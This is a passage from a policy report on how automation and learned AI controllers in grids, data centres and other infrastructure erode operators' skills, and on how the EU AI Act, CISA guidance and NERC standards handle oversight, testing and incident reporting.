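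How much deskilling matters depends on what happens after a failure. It matters little if a simple automatic controller can run the system indefinitely, or if the failure is too fast for anyone to respond, as in the last seconds before the Iberian blackout. Bainbridge concluded that failures within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Manual skill is most valuable in slower emergencies and in rare jobs such as restarting a grid after a blackout.

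### Drills, manual shifts and handing work back

Simulator drills are the obvious remedy for lost skill, beyond whatever training the law requires. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. She cites research in which people learned to detect some faults from pictures of a control panel. But learning to recognise known faults did not prepare people to deal with unknown ones. Because no simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies.

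Drills can also address misplaced trust. A trainer could freeze the alarm program halfway through an exercise, without warning, and time how long the operators take to notice. This would test for the 2003 problem better than an exercise in which every alarm works. An attention budget like the one in the grid contests would not help, because it limits how often a system interrupts people, and in 2003 the system gave no alarms.

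Scheduled manual operation gives operators practice on the real system, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of it in each shift. In a cooling plant this could cost little. If a learned controller saves 13 per cent of the energy and operators run the plant by hand for one hour in 24, the company gives up about half a percentage point of the saving, provided the operators do as well as the old rules. On a grid, an operator's mistake could do much more damage, and some control loops are too fast for a person to run.

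The colonoscopy studies gave mixed results, and they offer only indirect evidence about this remedy because neither tested a schedule designed to preserve skill. The Polish doctors worked without AI for nearly half of their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular manual work was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results suggest that performance returns to normal after a longer period without AI.

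The third remedy is automation that shares tasks or hands them back, so that operators stay involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several ways to divide a simulated control task between a person and a computer. Endsley and Kiris found that the amount of control people kept affected how much awareness they lost, which supports this remedy. Universidad Politécnica de Madrid reports on CODA, a system that predicts the mental state of air traffic controllers and adjusts the automation to suit. In simulations, it improved workload, stress and fatigue. The technology is at an early stage, and the university does not say in its announcement whether controllers kept their skills.

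Sharing a task with a computer can also make performance worse. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, operators did worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's too. People also need time to switch from watching to controlling, so the middle of an emergency may be the worst time for a system to hand work back. It should hand tasks back on quiet days, and the operator should always know which tasks the computer still has.

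The evidence is thus stronger for awareness than for skill, and none of it measures how operators performed in a real infrastructure failure after receiving one of these remedies. Drills are still the best first choice, because mistakes in a simulator harm nobody. An alarm that reports its own failure costs even less than drills.

### Can automation make room for harder skills?

Automation can be worth the loss of a skill. An operator who no longer corrects routine overloads may have more time to plan for storms, study unusual faults or train newcomers. Bainbridge's paper, the classic warning about automation, also cites evidence of such benefits. In one study, pilots with an autopilot reported planning more when their own aircraft had an emergency, apparently because they no longer had to fly it by hand. But they planned less when the trouble came from conditions outside, presumably because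 the autopilot was dealing with them. In another study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much more to do.

AI may also help train new operators. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, argue that expert grid operators have too little time to mentor newcomers. They propose an AI assistant that runs several simulation programs, so that trainees could explore how a grid behaves without first mastering each one. The proposal is reasonable, but it is not yet evidence that trainees learn more.

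*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later had better quality measures than doctors who trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. In the larger Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on but kept no significant improvement after it was removed, so it is unclear whether using the AI improved their own skill.

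The benefit also depends on how the company uses the time it saves. If a controller halves the routine work and operators spend the free hours practising how to restart the grid, they lose some skill at routine work but gain a rarer skill that may be worth more. If the company instead halves the number of operators, those who remain are just as busy and get less practice at both routine work and grid restarts.

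## What laws and reliability rules require of AI in infrastructure

Rules partly determine how well companies must train their operators and what those operators may switch off. In North America, mandatory reliability standards already cover the people who run the grid, whatever software they use. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for some learned controllers, but those duties do not apply until December 2027. CISA and its partner agencies give the most direct advice on AI in industrial plants, but following it is voluntary.

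### When a controller counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public mobile networks.

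The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives two ways to qualify as a safety component:

- by purpose, if the provider (the company that supplies the system) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property;
- by failure, if a fault in it would endanger them.

AI used solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety does not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this test can therefore cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

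In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with a narrower interpretation of the definition. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting a danger, limiting the damage or supervising another safety system. The government must also have designated the company using the system as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a designated grid company but not at a smaller one without that designation.

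The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also came out two months before the amended definition took effect. The final guidelines are expected by the end of 2026, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*.

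### From August 2026 to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply to infrastructure controllers from 2 December 2027. The European Union says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much.

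A system already in use by December 2027 is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without complying with them.

It is unclear what counts as a significant change in a controller that keeps learning. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their cooling controller daily. The Act allows a system that has passed its assessment to keep learning if the provider planned the changes beforehand, which suggests that routine retraining would not end the exemption. But an older controller would never have had an assessment in which to record such plans.

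### The definition applied to three systems

The table assumes that governments have designated all three companies as critical entities.

| System | Reason to call it high-risk | Reason not to | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling optimiser | A fault could overheat servers | Its purpose is to save energy, and a fallback controller can take over | Not high-risk |
| Grid-switching adviser | It informs decisions about overloaded lines | It only recommends, and operators can work without it | Unclear |
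| Automatic voltage controller | It acts directly, and a wrong voltage can disconnect power stations | The provider may present it as a way to reduce losses | High-risk |

A cooling controller like Google's can be classified as high-risk only because of the consequences of its failure. Overheating mainly threatens property. The general definition mentions property, but the clause that limits the exclusion for optimisation mentions only health and safety, so damage to servers may not be enough. *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's page of draft examples, lists a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk and network optimisation as not high-risk, but does not mention cooling. The classification would be less certain if the company removed the rule-based backup or if the servers handled emergency calls.

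TenneT's GridOptions, the switching adviser that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, is harder to classify because it resembles both the Commission's examples of high-risk systems and its examples of systems that are not high-risk. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is also not high-risk, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for missed warnings, like those at FirstEnergy in 2003.

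According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system can be high-risk under the draft guidelines even with a person involved, so the operator's approval does not settle whether an advisory system is high-risk. Such a system could also become essential without any change in its stated purpose if operators lost the ability to find good switching actions themselves.

The closest examples to the voltage controller come from road traffic. The European Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow, partly because the analysis does not directly trigger changes. By that logic, a controller that sets voltages is high-risk, and the Iberian blackout showed how much harm poor voltage control can do.

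A grid's voltage controller is better read as high-risk, although one of the original Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, supports the opposite view. The recital describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that the system does not need in order to function, and a grid needs voltage control. Read literally, the recital would make a controller less likely to be regulated the more essential it is. The articles contain no such condition, and a recital cannot override them.

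Most learned controllers in mobile networks probably fall outside the rules, since the Commission's examples exclude AI that optimises a network. The exclusion might not cover an energy-saving controller that switched off the only cell on a hillside, because people there could not call an ambulance.

### What the human-oversight article demands

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the oversight rule, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

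- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stop-button requirement is easy to meet in a cooling plant but harder to meet on a grid, which is unsafe without voltage control, so the button would have to start a fallback controller as well as stop the learned one.

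Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve each action. For a control loop that runs in milliseconds, a company could probably comply by approving the rules in advance and monitoring the results. The article does not use TM Forum's autonomy levels.

Under a separate article, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article requires drills or periods of manual operation, so a company could comply while its operators slowly lost the ability to take over. The Act's general rule on AI training already applies to every AI system, but since July it has required companies only to support their staff's knowledge of AI, not to guarantee any particular level.

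The EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. Among the high-risk uses listed alongside infrastructure, the Act requires outside assessors only for some biometric systems, such as face recognition.

### Advice from CISA and its partners

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their principles in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles cover operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. They are guidance, so they impose no duties or penalties.

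The agencies hold that people remain responsible for a plant's safety even when AI makes or proposes the decisions. The company that runs the plant cannot pass this responsibility to the software or its supplier.

They advise designing AI so that it can fail without disrupting critical operations, and including AI failures in the plant's emergency plans. They also warn that staff who depend on automation may lose the skills they need when it stops. Article 14 covers people's tendency to trust a system too much, but not this loss of skills.

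CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing AI away from live equipment first and continuing to evaluate it once it is in use. One reason is that a model can gradually stop matching the plant, a problem called drift, which the agencies list among the main risks.

The advice applies more widely than the AI Act because it does not depend on whether a government has designated the company or whether the AI is a safety component. The owner of an ordinary cooling plant can follow all of it.

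### NERC's papers and its binding standards

NERC, the North American reliability body, has addressed AI in a white paper and in comments to the US Department of Energy, but neither document creates any duties. The white paper covers AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association reports that it describes an increasingly complex power system and a surge of research and new products. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* responds to the department's question about how AI could improve the grid and concentrates on the potential benefits.

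In the United States, a company can be fined more than a million dollars per day for each violation of NERC's reliability standards. The standards below do not mention machine learning, but they apply whatever software the control room uses.

| Standard | What it requires | What it means for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 | The grid company must act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable | The company remains responsible for what the controller does |
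| PER-003 | Certified operators must staff the real-time positions | A controller cannot replace the certified operator |
| PER-005 | The company must train operators for its list of real-time tasks, and check their ability within six months of a change to a task | A controller that changes an operator's task should lead to a new check |
| TOP-010 | Operators must receive a notification if their alarm software fails | A failure like FirstEnergy's should no longer go unnoticed for so long |
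| EOP-004 | The company must report large disturbances | A controller's fault counts if the disturbance is large enough |

PER-005 also requires some companies to give their operators emergency training on a simulator. Of these rules, this requirement comes closest to a remedy for deskilling. But if a learned controller takes over a task completely, the company may remove that task from its list, and then nobody has to train for it.

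These standards cover the high-voltage grid, so they do not apply to mobile networks or to cooling in data centres.

### Who may stop it, and what happens after a fault

| Question | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | CISA guidance | NERC standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the system? | The people whom the user assigns to oversee it | The plant's own staff | The certified operators on shift |
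| What must be tested? | The AI, before sale, by its provider | The AI, before and during use (advice only) | Operators' abilities, and the effect of some software changes on cybersecurity |
| What must be reported? | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | Nothing, though emergency plans should cover AI | Large disturbances, within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later |
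| Who is liable? | Provider and user can face fines, while other laws govern compensation | Nobody, under the guidance itself | The grid company can face fines, while other laws govern compensation |

NERC's standards and the AI Act differ most in their testing requirements. NERC's standards require companies to check their operators, but not the quality of a learned controller's decisions. The AI Act requires providers to test those decisions, though they don't have to show that a particular operator could take over in time.

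The reporting rules also leave gaps. If a faulty learned controller cut off 400 megawatts of demand for 40 minutes and nobody was hurt, a large American grid company would have to report an uncontrolled loss of this size because it exceeds 300 megawatts and 15 minutes. But the standard does not specifically require the company to report that a learned controller was involved.

In Europe, once the high-risk rules apply, the provider would have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. But the power came back after 40 minutes, and even the Iberian blackout was over within 16 hours, so a provider could argue that neither was irreversible. The provider would also have to report a death within 10 days and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. Separate EU rules on critical entities require an electricity company to notify its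 government of a significant disruption within 24 hours, so the authorities would probably learn about the power cut, but perhaps not about the controller.

None of the three requires a report when a safeguard works, so the public would still not learn how often a controller like Google's depends on its safeguards.

Compensation is the least settled of the four questions. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the AI Act contains no liability rules and that the EU withdrew a separate proposal for them. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault. However, it compensates only individuals, so a grid company whose transformers burn out has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which varies. In the United States, compensation depends largely on state law and on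 utilities' supply terms, which often limit claims for outages.

### The industry's objections

Eurelectric, which represents the European electricity industry, asked the Commission to count only AI that directly affects safety. It argued that a broader definition would add paperwork without improving safety. The July amendment largely meets this request by excluding pure optimisation.

Others object that the definition is too narrow. The Florence School of Regulation reports concern that it may leave out demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' electricity use to suit the grid. This concern is reasonable, because if one controller ran 200,000 heat pumps of 3 kilowatts each, a single wrong command could switch 600 megawatts at once, not far below the 727 megawatts that Spain lost near Badajoz. Yet the provider could sell the controller as a way to lower bills, and the company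 that ran it might never be designated a critical entity.

Eurelectric also asked whether a company that builds its own high-risk system has the duties of both provider and user, including assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights. Most of the answer is already in the Act, which treats a company that develops a system under its own name for its own use as both provider and user, but exempts critical infrastructure from the assessment.

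The complaint about documentation is stronger. Smaller companies may now use a simplified form, but a large grid company has gained little except more time to comply. The argument for keeping the records is that investigators need them, as the gaps in the data on the Iberian blackout showed. A learned controller without logs would be even harder to investigate.
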